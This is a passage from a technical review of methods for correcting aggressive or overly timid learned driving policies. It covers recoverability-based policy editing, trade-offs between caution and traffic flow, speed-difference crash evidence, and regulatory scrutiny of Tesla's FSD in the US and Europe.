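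These repairs made the car faster overall because Apollo was often too timid. In some of the eight original failures the car pushed into other traffic, but in others it got stuck behind an obstacle. FixDrive can correct both kinds because Apollo has named settings for distances and speeds. A typical learned policy has no setting for following distance that a rule could change, unless its designers trained it to accept one, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did with reward weights.

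### Editing only the situations that need it

Recoverability Policy Editing changes a neural network directly, but only in situations where the original policy would eventually fail and a correction can still help. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) defines these situations with two sets. The feasible set contains every situation from which the original policy would never collide or leave the road. The recoverable set contains situations outside the feasible set from which some sequence of corrections would bring the car safely back into it.

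In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a lorry that holds 10 m/s, and the car's policy never brakes harder than 3 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the car needs a gap of 20² / (2 × 3), or about 67 m, to slow to the lorry's speed without hitting it. If it braked at 8 m/s², it would need 25 m. If the gap is more than 67 m, the situation is feasible for the policy. If the gap is between 25 and 67 m, the car would hit the lorry under its policy, but harder braking can still prevent the collision. Below 25 m, braking alone cannot prevent it.

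At a gap of 50 m, the correction only has to do part of the braking. After braking at 8 m/s² for 0.56 seconds, the gap is 40 m and the closing speed is 15.5 m/s, which the original policy can handle with its gentler braking. The car is then back in the feasible set, and the correction can end.

Guan and Li build the edited policy by adding a correction to the original output:

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

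A gated residual keeps the original policy π frozen and uses a new network to supply a correction δ. A gate g, which is either 0 or 1, controls whether the correction is applied. When g = 0, the output is exactly that of π.

In theory, a program finds the feasible set by elimination. It starts with all situations that are safe at the moment and repeatedly removes those from which the original policy's next step leads to a removed or unsafe situation. For situations outside the feasible set, a second function measures how quickly the car can return:

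$$G(s) = \beta\,\max_a\, G(s')$$

Here s′ is the situation that follows action a, and β is a discount factor below 1. G is 1 inside the feasible set and 0 after a collision, so it equals βⁿ if the car returns to the feasible set in n steps and 0 if it never returns. Training alternates between estimating G for the current correction and improving the correction to raise G.

Real traffic has too many possible situations to calculate either function exactly, so networks estimate both. The feasibility network F learns from simulated drives of limited length. If a drive ends without a failure, all its situations are labelled 1. If it fails, all situations up to the failure are labelled 0. On the road, the gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it closes when F rises above 0.9. Between these thresholds, the gate stays as it is.

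The only highway test was a simple scenario with an on-ramp and a construction zone, in which the car's forward speed was fixed and the policy controlled only its sideways speed. The estimated recoverable set grew during training until it matched the true one. Some positions on the on-ramp were safe under a different policy, but the car could not get from them back to situations the original policy could handle, so the method made no correction there.

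### Results on city scenarios

The main test used 1,708 city scenarios from nuPlan, selected to include rare and hazardous situations. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. Guan and Li compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning that adjusted the whole network and used the same training scenarios.

| | Original policy | Recoverability Policy Editing | Whole network retrained |
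|---|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | – | 48.0% (117 of 244) | 45.5% (111 of 244) |
| Retention rate | – | 99.1% (1,451 of 1,464) | 59.5% (871 of 1,464) |
| Newly unsafe scenarios | – | 13 | 593 |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The two methods repaired nearly the same number of failures, but retraining caused so many new ones that the total almost tripled. Editing reduced safety incidents by 48% according to the abstract, or by 43% after counting the 13 new failures it caused. By the same calculation as for ADReFT, editing would reduce total failures if more than about 1.8% of drives would otherwise fail.

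In the originally safe scenarios, the edited policy's average scores for risk, comfort, efficiency and compliance with traffic rules all stayed within half a point of the original policy's on a 100-point scale. The retrained policy had apparently become hastier, although the reinforcement learning was meant to make it safer. It scored better on efficiency but much worse on risk, comfort and compliance.

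This comparison is weaker evidence against retraining in general than it appears. The retraining used only scenarios in which the original policy had failed, so it did not reward keeping good behaviour elsewhere. Guan and Li mention common remedies, such as penalising departures from the original policy, but did not include one in the comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues tested such a penalty on a motorway merge. A fairer baseline would use this kind of penalty and include ordinary driving in the training data.

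Editing did not correct every unsafe scenario. The gate opened in about 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios. It stayed closed in the other 42 because the networks classified the situation as either safe or beyond recovery. The car still failed in 85 of the scenarios where the gate opened. Corrections were active 39% of the time in the unsafe scenarios and 1.2% of the time in the safe ones.

### A repair that made the car faster

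One scenario shows why slowing down is not always the right correction. The car was approaching a red light at 7.7 m/s when another vehicle began to enter its path from the side, then stopped to let it pass. The original policy kept slowing for the light, the other vehicle moved off again, and they collided after 14.1 seconds.

The edited policy intervened three times, for a total of 2.1 seconds, and sped the car up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s. That was 2.3 m/s faster than the car was going when it crashed under the original policy, and it got past the other vehicle. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two interventions, the car crashed. Without the third, it still got past, but with less room. ADReFT could not have made this repair because it only reduces speed.

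The car avoided the collision, but it accelerated towards a red light and passed within 0.53 m of the other vehicle, which followed a recorded path and could not react. The repair rate counts this as a success because it measures only collisions and departures from the drivable area. A monitor for aggressive driving might well flag the same manoeuvre.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy keeps the car safe after any disturbance that leaves it in the feasible or recoverable set. Much of this follows from the definition of the recoverable set, which contains only situations with a safe way back. They also show that the ideal correction finds the fastest way back and that the gate opens at the right moment.

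It also assumes deterministic dynamics, in which the current situation and the car's action fully determine what happens next. Other drivers' intentions are part of that situation, but the car cannot observe them. In the red-light scenario, the car was going to crash under the original policy, so it was by definition outside the feasible set from the start. Yet the feasibility network's output started close to 1 and fell below 0.3 only after 9 seconds. The network was using the car's observations to estimate the chance of staying safe, which is useful but is not the quantity in the proof.

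The 13 newly unsafe scenarios are further evidence of the difference. With exact sets, the gate would never open during a drive that the original policy could complete safely. In practice, it opened in about 85 of those drives (5.8%), and roughly one in seven of those 85 then ended in failure.

Several features of the implementation could explain such errors. A drive labelled safe may have ended just before a collision. The feasibility network uses the original model's encoding of the scene, so it may miss the same hazards. The threshold for G is also permissive. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a value of 0.1 could mean a return that is certain but takes about 230 steps, or a one-in-ten chance of an immediate return. In the second case, opening the gate may still be the best choice, but it cannot guarantee safety. The evidence for the method is therefore its test results,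 which come from city traffic.

Correcting aggressive highway driving would also require a different definition of failure. A policy that tailgates for hours without a collision stays in the feasible set, so the gate never opens. Designers could count a short gap as a failure, with an allowance for when another driver cuts in, like the three seconds in the rule by Maierhofer and colleagues. Guan and Li did not test such a definition.

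## What caution costs in journey time and traffic flow

A corrected policy usually drives more slowly, leaves longer gaps, or both. Lower speed mainly delays the people in the car, while longer gaps mainly reduce how many cars a busy road can carry.

### The cost to one car

At 120 km/h, a car covers 20 km in 10 minutes. At 110 km/h, the trip takes 55 seconds longer, and the car's braking distance is 16% shorter. The same reduction in speed adds more time at lower speeds. Slowing from 90 to 80 km/h adds 100 seconds over 20 km.

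Keeping a longer gap barely delays a single car. A driver who drops back from one second behind the leader to two arrives one second later. Other drivers may move into the gap, but even if the driver drops back again each time, ten cut-ins add less than half a minute. Refusing to overtake causes a much longer delay. A car that follows a lorry at 90 km/h for the whole 20 km takes 13.3 minutes.

### Switching between timid and aggressive driving

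A policy can limit the delay by driving cautiously only when there is danger. The gatekeeper tested by Walters and colleagues switched between two hand-written styles. In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) trained both the styles and the switch. Their method, H-ReIL, uses imitation learning to produce an aggressive policy, which is fast but often collides, and a timid one, which slows down at the slightest risk. It then uses reinforcement learning to train another network to choose which policy drives for the next few steps. The reward includes a small penalty for every step and a large one for a collision.

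The researchers tested H-ReIL in five simulated near-accident scenes. Two resemble motorway driving: following a car that sometimes stops abruptly, and merging in front of a car that may accelerate to close the gap. The others involve a junction, a left turn and an oncoming car in the wrong lane. Across 100 runs per scene in CARLA, H-ReIL collided about as rarely as the timid driver and finished sooner. It also collided less often than the aggressive driver and a single policy trained on recordings of both styles. The results are shown in graphs, without exact rates or times. The researchers also weighted the two penalties so that neither style would always be better, which favours a method that switches between them.

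In another test, Cao and colleagues ran the junction scene 500 times and counted how many runs ended safely within various time limits. The aggressive driver completed the most runs when the limit was short, but a longer limit did not increase its total because its remaining runs had ended in crashes. The policy trained on both styles had learned to drive in either style but not when to use each, and it finished some runs in 20–22 seconds and others in 25–28 seconds.

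Cao and colleagues also recruited 49 people online to rate merges on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated H-ReIL significantly higher than the aggressive driver, the timid driver and the policy trained on both styles (p < 0.005).

### Overcorrection

Too strong a correction can create new dangers. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) trained cars by imitation in a racing simulator and added rewards for behaviour they wanted to encourage. When the reward for avoiding collisions was too high, the car overreacted to the car ahead. It turned repeatedly from side to side, which increased tyre friction and slowed it dramatically. Such driving could pass a test that counts only collisions, but on a motorway it would endanger cars behind and alongside.

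A milder correction worked better in a bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation* (Toadere, 2025). Toadere used a form of Q-learning that predicts 50 possible returns for each action, ordered from worst to best, instead of a single average. The standard version chooses the action with the highest average over all 50, while the risk-averse versions average only the lowest 20 or 5.

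Suppose overtaking gives a return of 34 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time, when there is a crash. Staying behind always gives 30. Overtaking averages 31.1, so the standard version overtakes. The worst 40% of overtaking outcomes average only 26.8, so a risk-averse version stays behind.

Toadere trained each version five times in highway-env with the default reward weights and tested every trained policy on 1,000 drives per road. The table gives the average reward and the share of drives that ended in a collision.

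| Values averaged | Three lanes, as in training | Four lanes | Aggressive traffic | Denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 31.2; 15.4% | 32.6; 5.2% | 28.3; 25.0% | 15.6; 86.8% |
| Lowest 20 | 31.7; 8.7% | 32.4; 2.7% | 28.8; 20.1% | 16.1; 83.9% |
| Lowest 5 | 31.4; 5.7% | 31.7; 4.4% | 29.6; 13.0% | 15.5; 84.6% |

On the training road, the most cautious version had 63% fewer collisions than the standard one, with no loss of reward. On four lanes, however, it earned less reward than the version that averaged 20 values, and it crashed at least as often. Caution hardly helped in denser traffic, perhaps because the predictions were wrong there.

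Speed is only one part of the reward, so these figures do not show how much slower the cautious versions drove. Reward was also a poor guide to safety in this experiment. On four lanes, the standard version earned the most reward but crashed nearly twice as often as the version that averaged 20 values. Toadere concludes that the default reward is badly designed, as the earlier calculation from its formula also suggested.

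### Plotting speed against collisions

A fairer comparison is to measure speed and safety separately, testing every policy in the same traffic and plotting its average speed against its collisions per 1,000 km. Each policy is then one point on the graph, and testing a method at several settings, such as different penalty weights, gives the points on its trade-off curve.

One policy beats another only if it is faster without crashing more often, or crashes less often without being slower. If it is faster but crashes more often, someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable to prevent a crash. Driving a million kilometres at 110 km/h instead of 120 takes about 760 extra hours. If the lower speed prevents one crash over that distance, the trade-off is about 760 hours of delay per crash prevented.

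*Act Better by Timing*, by Li and colleagues, gives such figures for city driving. Their policy blends the actions of a learned driver and a cautious planner, and relies more on the planner when another network predicts that waiting would be better. The table shows the share of successful runs and the average crossing time.

| Policy | Junction | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious planner alone | 89.6%; 11.3 s | 79.7%; 27.3 s |
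| Blended policy | 88.1%; 8.5 s | 91.2%; 16.1 s |
| Lagrangian training | 82.8%; 9.2 s | about 87%; 19.2 s |

The blended policy is faster and succeeds more often than the policy from Lagrangian training at both the junction and the roundabout. At the junction, the blended policy is 2.9 seconds faster than the planner but succeeds slightly less often, though the difference in success is small enough to be due to chance. At the roundabout, the planner is both slower and less successful than the blended policy, so a slow policy is not necessarily a safe one. The planner sometimes stopped there for a long time because it could find no acceptable path, and it predicted other cars' movements poorly on the curved road.

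### How many cars fit in a lane

The effect of longer gaps on a busy road follows from a short calculation. In steady traffic at speed v, each car takes up the gap vT, where T is the time headway, plus a fixed length L for the car itself and a small standstill distance. Front bumpers then pass a given point every (vT + L)/v seconds, so the hourly flow in one lane is

$$q = \frac{3600}{T + L/v}$$

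*Throughput of Freeway Networks under Ramp Metering Subject to Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2023) uses the same expression for the shortest safe time between front bumpers. With v = 30 m/s and L = 7 m, it gives these flows:

| Time headway | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 2,920 |
| 1.5 s | 2,080 |
| 2.0 s | 1,610 |

Increasing every headway from 1.5 to 2 seconds reduces capacity by 22%, but slowing from 30 to 25 m/s at a headway of 1.5 seconds reduces it by less than 3%. If only 10% of cars keep 2 seconds and the rest keep 1.5, capacity falls by about 3%. If half of them keep 2 seconds, it falls by 13%. On a quiet road, the longer headway does not slow traffic, because a lane carrying 1,000 cars per hour has room for every car to keep 2 seconds.

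The same formula gives the traffic flow when cars keep the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). When both cars travel at 30 m/s, the braking values used earlier and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds require a gap of 39 m, which allows about 2,340 cars per hour. A reaction time of 1 second requires 60 m and reduces the flow to 1,610. If the follower reacts in 0.5 seconds but must allow for a leader that stops instantly, the gap is 95 m and the flow is about 1,060.

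*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that leaving gaps long enough to allow for the hardest-braking vehicle, such as a race car, would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers.

In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) argue that RSS can prevent nearly all crashes without reducing traffic flow. They work for Mobileye, the company that proposed RSS. They suggest a driver-assistance system that brakes gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, instead of braking hard at the last moment, which risks a collision from behind. They estimate that the system would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, and expect most drivers to accept its mild interventions.

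Gentler braking requires a larger gap, however. In their formula, the rear car increases its braking gradually, at a rate set by a limit on jerk. With the same braking values as before and both cars at 30 m/s, a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ requires a gap of 36 m, or a headway of 1.2 seconds. A more comfortable limit of 2 m/s³ requires 62 m, or just over 2 seconds. Whether the system preserves traffic flow therefore depends on how gently it brakes and how closely people followed each other before it was introduced.

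Designers can recover some capacity by using less pessimistic assumptions in the formula. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced the assumed maximum acceleration during the reaction time with the car's most recent acceleration, or zero if it was braking, and added a standstill gap. In steady driving with the values above, this would shorten the 39 m gap by about 5 m before adding the standstill gap.

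The modified formula was tested in 6,146 car-following scenes recorded on Shanghai freeways, 223 of them near-crashes. It gave higher average speeds and shorter gaps than the original. In most near-crashes, it also gave a longer average minimum time to collision than the human drivers had, at 3.4 seconds with one controller and 4.1 seconds with another, compared with about 1.6 seconds. The tests covered how a car follows the one ahead, so they did not measure the effect on a whole road.

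### Evidence from adaptive cruise control

The best evidence on traffic flow across whole roads comes from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead. These systems mostly use conventional controllers, but a learned policy that kept the same gaps would take up the same space. *Future Effective Capacity* (Grahn, Silverstein and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Department of Transportation, found that simulations usually predict higher capacity because they assume automated cars will follow closely, typically with gaps of 0.7–1.4 seconds, compared with 1.4–2.0 seconds for human drivers.

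Cars on sale keep longer gaps. The international standard for adaptive cruise control requires a default gap of between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. One study in the review, by Calvert and colleagues, found desired gaps of 1.2–1.8 seconds with cruise control and 0.5–1.5 seconds for human drivers. In another, Gorter studied eight drivers for at least four months. With cruise control on, their average headway rose more in denser traffic, by 17% in free flow, 26% near capacity and 40% in congestion. Drivers kept the factory setting even when they agreed it was too long.

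Shang and Stern compared the two sets of assumptions and found that simulated capacity rose by 7% with an idealised controller in every car, but fell by 35% with controllers fitted to measurements of commercial systems. The formula above gives a similar loss if every headway lengthens from 1.0 to 1.7 seconds.

Studies of mixed traffic have produced conflicting results. Calvert and colleagues found no improvement in flow until 70% of cars used cruise control, whereas James and colleagues found an improvement below 25% and a loss above 75%. The two groups used different cars and driving models, so neither study's thresholds are a reliable guide to other automated cars.

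Caution can also save travel time by preventing crashes. Grahn and colleagues cite an estimate that incidents cause 25% of total delays in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They found few studies that include these avoided delays when estimating capacity, so most estimates of how much caution slows traffic leave out some of the time it saves.

### Stop-and-go waves and merging

Longer headways can make traffic smoother. Suppose a leader slows from 30 to 26 m/s and its follower, which aims for a headway of 1.5 seconds, makes the same change 2 seconds later. The gap shrinks by 4 × 2 = 8 m, but the follower needs only 4 × 1.5 = 6 m less room at the lower speed. The gap is now 2 m too short, so the follower has to slow below 26 m/s to restore it. If each following car reacts in the same way, the drop in speed grows along the line until some cars stop. In this simple model, the drop grows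 whenever the reaction time is longer than the headway.

Makridis and colleagues measured reaction times of 1.7–2.5 seconds in five cars with commercial cruise control and found that the systems amplified disturbances. Designers can prevent this with longer headways, which reduce road capacity, or with faster reactions, which leave capacity unchanged. A policy that brakes unnecessarily also creates more disturbances.

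Merging is harder for a cautious car because it needs a safe gap both ahead and behind. At 30 m/s, a 5 m car that keeps 1.5 seconds plus 2 m on each side needs a gap of 99 m. In a lane at capacity with the same headway, the gaps are only 47 m. If traffic is evenly spaced, a large enough gap exists only when the lane carries no more than half its capacity, about 1,040 cars per hour. In heavier traffic, the car has to find an unusually long gap or rely on others to make room. Ramp signals hold cars back until there is space, which moves the delay from the motorway to the ramp.

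According to Grahn and colleagues, analyses of Waymo data found that the company's automated cars took longer to change lanes than human drivers and left larger gaps ahead and behind. Against that cost, following drivers had a steadier ride after an automated car moved in ahead of them. The net effect on road capacity is still unknown.

### Is it dangerous to drive slower than other traffic?

A car that drives slower than the surrounding traffic has more encounters with other vehicles, and a common objection to cautious policies is that this makes it a hazard. If a lane carries 1,000 cars per hour at 120 km/h, about 170 of them will catch up each hour with a car doing 100 km/h, and each will have to brake or change lanes. But a car doing 140 km/h would catch up with just as many, and its crashes would be more severe.

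Early crash studies found a U-shaped curve, with higher crash risk for cars much slower or much faster than average, which seemed to support the objection. However, many of the slow cars were turning or preparing to turn. A research synthesis from the Federal Highway Administration describes West and Dunn's 1971 report, in which turning vehicles accounted for 44% of crashes. When those crashes were excluded, the extra risk of driving much slower than average was much smaller, and the highest risk was for cars more than two standard deviations above the average speed.

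Measurement error can also produce a U-shaped curve. Researchers can measure ordinary traffic directly but often have to estimate a crashed car's speed afterwards. Suppose speed has no effect on risk, true speeds have a standard deviation of 10 km/h, and the errors in the estimates for crashed cars have the same standard deviation. About 2.3% of ordinary cars travel more than 20 km/h below the average, but 7.9% of crashed cars will appear to. Driving that far below or above the average then looks more than three times as risky as it is.

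Later reviews find clear evidence that faster cars crash more often, but no clear evidence that slower cars do. *How do speed differences affect road safety*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, concludes that cars faster than average have a higher crash risk, while the risk for slower cars is neither higher nor lower. *Driving speed and the risk of road crashes* also found a higher crash rate for faster cars in every study it reviewed, but the evidence on much slower cars was inconclusive. The International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* examined eleven cases in which countries changed speed limits or introduced automatic speed control, and found that higher speeds went with more frequent and more severe crashes.

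Roads with larger speed differences have more crashes, but the usual measures of those differences don't show whether slow cars contribute to them. The National Academies' *Managing Speed* lists several measures, including the standard deviation and the difference between the 15th and 85th percentiles. A few very fast drivers can raise the standard deviation as much as a few very slow ones. A slow driver's own crash record can understate that driver's effect, because it leaves out crashes between other cars that were trying to get past.

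This evidence gives little reason to worry about a policy that drives steadily at 110 km/h in traffic doing 120 km/h. It is less reassuring about a policy that brakes without warning or hesitates at the end of a ramp, because researchers removed similar slowing and manoeuvring from the crash data.

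## What cars on public roads show

Much of the public evidence on how learned driving policies behave in ordinary traffic comes from two American companies, Tesla and Waymo. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Waymo runs driverless taxis.

When one of these cars drives aggressively, its maker may have chosen that style by writing a rule or offering a setting, or the system may have learned it in training. The remedy depends on the cause, because a company can switch off a setting but has to retrain the system or override what it learned. Outsiders seldom see the software or the training data, so they have to infer the cause from the company's announcements and the cars' behaviour. In several of the cases below, that evidence is not enough to identify the cause.

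### Crash counts, complaints, videos and road tests

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crash counts | How often cars hit something over a known distance | Tailgating and cut-ins that end without contact |
| Complaints | That a kind of behaviour occurs | How often it occurs, since satisfied owners rarely write in |
| Videos | What a car did at one place and time | How typical it was, and often which software and settings were active |
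| Small road tests | How often a common behaviour occurs on the tested roads | Rare events, other roads and later software |

A crash rate also depends on what counts as a crash. American rules require operators of driverless cars to report any contact with a vehicle, a person or property. By that definition, Waymo had 797 crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Ordinary drivers don't report most such contacts. Researchers at America's Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 automated-vehicle crashes to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

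After a crash involving a driver-assistance system, it is often unclear whether the driver or the system was in control. In Texas, a Tesla ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In October 2026, another Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian freeway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The car's logs could show whether FSD was on. Even if it was, driving into a parked police car suggests a failure to detect the danger more than an aggressive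 style.

### Rolling stops and "Mad Max"

Tesla's rolling stop is the clearest case of a chosen style. An early test version of FSD let a car pass an all-way stop sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had low speed limits. Tesla had written this behaviour as a function with its own speed threshold, although a network trained on human driving might also have learned it, since many drivers do the same. In early 2022, after talks with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the function. It told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes from rolling stops.

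A second recall, in February 2023, covered about 363,000 cars and had less clear causes. The recall notice listed driving straight on from a turn-only lane, incomplete stops and a slow response to changes in the speed limit. It also listed a possible failure to take enough account of drivers who set a speed above the limit. This last fault involves a setting that Tesla offered, but driving straight on from a turn-only lane looks like an unintended error.

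In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving profile called "Mad Max". According to its release notes, the profile drives faster and changes lanes more often than the "Hurry" profile. Some drivers reported on social media that their cars exceeded posted limits in this mode. NHTSA said that it was in contact with Tesla to gather information and that the human driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

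Tesla chose to offer this style and the driver chooses to use it, but the cause of a particular manoeuvre is harder to establish. The release notes describe speed and the number of lane changes but give no minimum gap. If a car in this mode cuts in too closely, the profile may specify gaps of that size, or the network may have learned to squeeze in when the profile is set for more lane changes. Comparing the same merges under several profiles would help separate these explanations, because a gap that stays short even in the calmest profile is unlikely to come from the setting.

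### American investigations

The same month, NHTSA opened a wider investigation, covering 2.88 million vehicles, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) describes the initial evidence as 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Other reports described cars changing lanes into oncoming traffic.

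These violations were presumably unintended, since Tesla is unlikely to offer a driving style that runs red lights. Some owners complained that FSD did not recognise traffic signals correctly, which would be a perception error. Others said that it did not stop fully at a red light, which could also be a learned habit. A report of a car passing a red light looks much the same in either case. A rate cannot be calculated from the 58 reports, because nobody knows how many violations went unreported.

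NHTSA opened the investigation as a preliminary evaluation, to decide whether there may be a safety defect. If the evidence suggests a real and significant problem, the next stage is an engineering analysis, and a recall may follow, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In March 2026, NHTSA moved a different FSD investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars, to that second stage. That investigation concerns poor visibility, for example from sun glare or dust, so it has little to do with aggressive driving. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* still listed the inquiry into traffic violations among NHTSA's actions and did not mention a move to the second stage or a recall.

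NHTSA is also considering a petition about Tesla's own taxis, which allegedly speed in active school zones. The evidence is three social media videos and, by NHTSA's count, four incidents, with no reported crashes or injuries. NHTSA puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The regulator has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation. Videos can show that a car was speeding, but not whether it missed the school-zone sign, copied the cars around it or followed a speed setting Tesla chose.

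### Driving above the limit in Europe

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. In Europe, authorities must approve a system before customers can use it. This requirement has forced Tesla to say openly that it wants its cars to exceed speed limits.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. RDW stresses that the driver must always remain in control and that the European version is not comparable with the American one. Evidence about the "Mad Max" profile therefore does not directly apply to Europe. The European version has no such profiles but has two other speed functions, described in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). "Speed Offset" lets the driver set a margin above the limit, and "Contextual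 Max Speed" adjusts the car's maximum speed to the traffic.

In *Article 39*, its submission to regulators, Tesla asks for an exemption so that the car can match surrounding traffic even when this means exceeding the speed limit it has detected. According to the same document, FSD's core network learns by imitating high-quality, safe human driving, and Tesla's trained operators drove about two million miles by hand in Europe to collect training and validation data. Learned habits may therefore influence the car's speed within the permitted range, but it is Tesla that permits the car to exceed the limit.

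To support the exemption, Tesla analysed 708 randomly chosen moments from its European test fleet. At each moment, the function had raised the maximum speed above the limit, the car was speeding, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead or behind. After Tesla excluded slow traffic, 680 moments remained. The car was faster than the median speed of the surrounding vehicles in only 12 of them, and never faster than the fastest vehicle.

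This is reasonable evidence that the car seldom drives faster than the surrounding traffic when it speeds with other vehicles nearby. It does not show how often the car speeds or by how much, since every sample was a moment of speeding. The samples also exclude empty roads. A car doing 139 km/h in a 100 km/h zone would pass the test if the only other vehicle nearby were doing 140. The analysis does not measure the gaps between vehicles either, so the car could be tailgating that vehicle and still pass.

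Tesla argues that the function corrects for wrongly detected limits, which could otherwise leave the car driving much more slowly than other traffic. This is sensible when the system reads a limit of 120 as 80. But a car that follows the traffic will also exceed limits it has read correctly, and research on speed differences gives little reason to think that slightly faster traffic endangers a car driving steadily at the limit. A few cars matching the median speed hardly affect it, but if most cars did so, nothing in the rule would bring the median back to the limit.

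Governments disagree about whether a supervised system may speed. The Swedish Transport Administration wrote that systematic speeding by automated systems "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation, and recommended a vote against approval unless Tesla removed the feature. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, has asked the EU to reject both speed functions. Its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argues that the offset is unlawful. An Estonian official shared the concern about speeding but said Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority also holds the driver responsible for keeping to the limit.

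Germany has proposed a compromise. Its transport ministry and Tesla agreed that the car may drive up to 10% above the speed limit, as Stan reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026). Where the limit is 120 km/h, the car could drive at 132 km/h, which lengthens its braking distance by 21%.

A percentage cap on speeding works only if the car detects the speed limit correctly. *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety group, tested the system in city traffic and found that it exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches. A headline in Claims Journal's coverage, which includes *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), summarises the Belgian finding as frequent misreading of speed limits. If the car detects a 50 km/h limit on a 30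 km/h street, a 10% cap applied to the detected limit still allows 55 km/h. A calmer driving style would not correct this kind of speeding, because it would be a perception error. The test is good evidence of a common fault on the streets tested, but it does not show how often the system speeds on motorways, where limits change less often.

Tesla now calls its system Tesla Assisted Driving because of regulators' concerns about the old name. The EU committee that decides on approval discussed it on 6 October 2026. The agenda allowed 25 minutes and no vote, according to Tesla Mag's *FSD en Europe*. The next meeting was postponed from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote is possible then. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Twelve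 countries already allow the system, according to Antena 3's *Sistemul Tesla care permite mașinilor să vireze, să frâneze și să accelereze*. If the EU rejects it, the existing national approvals will become invalid, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026).

### Tesla's European safety figures

Tesla reports that cars using FSD have driven 16.6 million km on Dutch highways without a collision. At the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, drivers would have had about 20 crashes over that distance. The record is encouraging, but the American average includes city streets and older cars. A fair comparison would use similar new Teslas driven by hand on the same roads under the same conditions.

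If human drivers in such cars had one collision per 10 million km, they would have about a 19% chance of covering 16.6 million km without one. Zero collisions over this distance rules out a true rate above about one per 5.5 million km, at the usual 95% confidence level. The count also depends on how a collision is defined. In its submission to regulators, Tesla gives events in which the airbags nearly deployed as an example of low-severity collisions, so a count on that basis could miss a light scrape.

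Drivers also choose when to use the system, and may switch it on in light traffic but drive by hand in snow, roadworks or a difficult merge. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. The driver can also take over before a dangerous manoeuvre ends in a crash. The resulting crash rate describes the car and an attentive driver together, so it cannot show how the policy would behave alone.

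RDW's figures have similar limits. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents" by June 2026, an average of about 600 km per car. The statement does not define a relevant incident, and speeding or following too closely without a collision would probably not count as one.

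In Tesla's earlier tests with its own drivers, FSD covered about 1.6 million km in Europe without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. Trained operators driving by hand in the same programme covered about 3.1 million km, also without a collision. These distances are too short for the counts to show whether FSD or manual driving has the lower collision rate.

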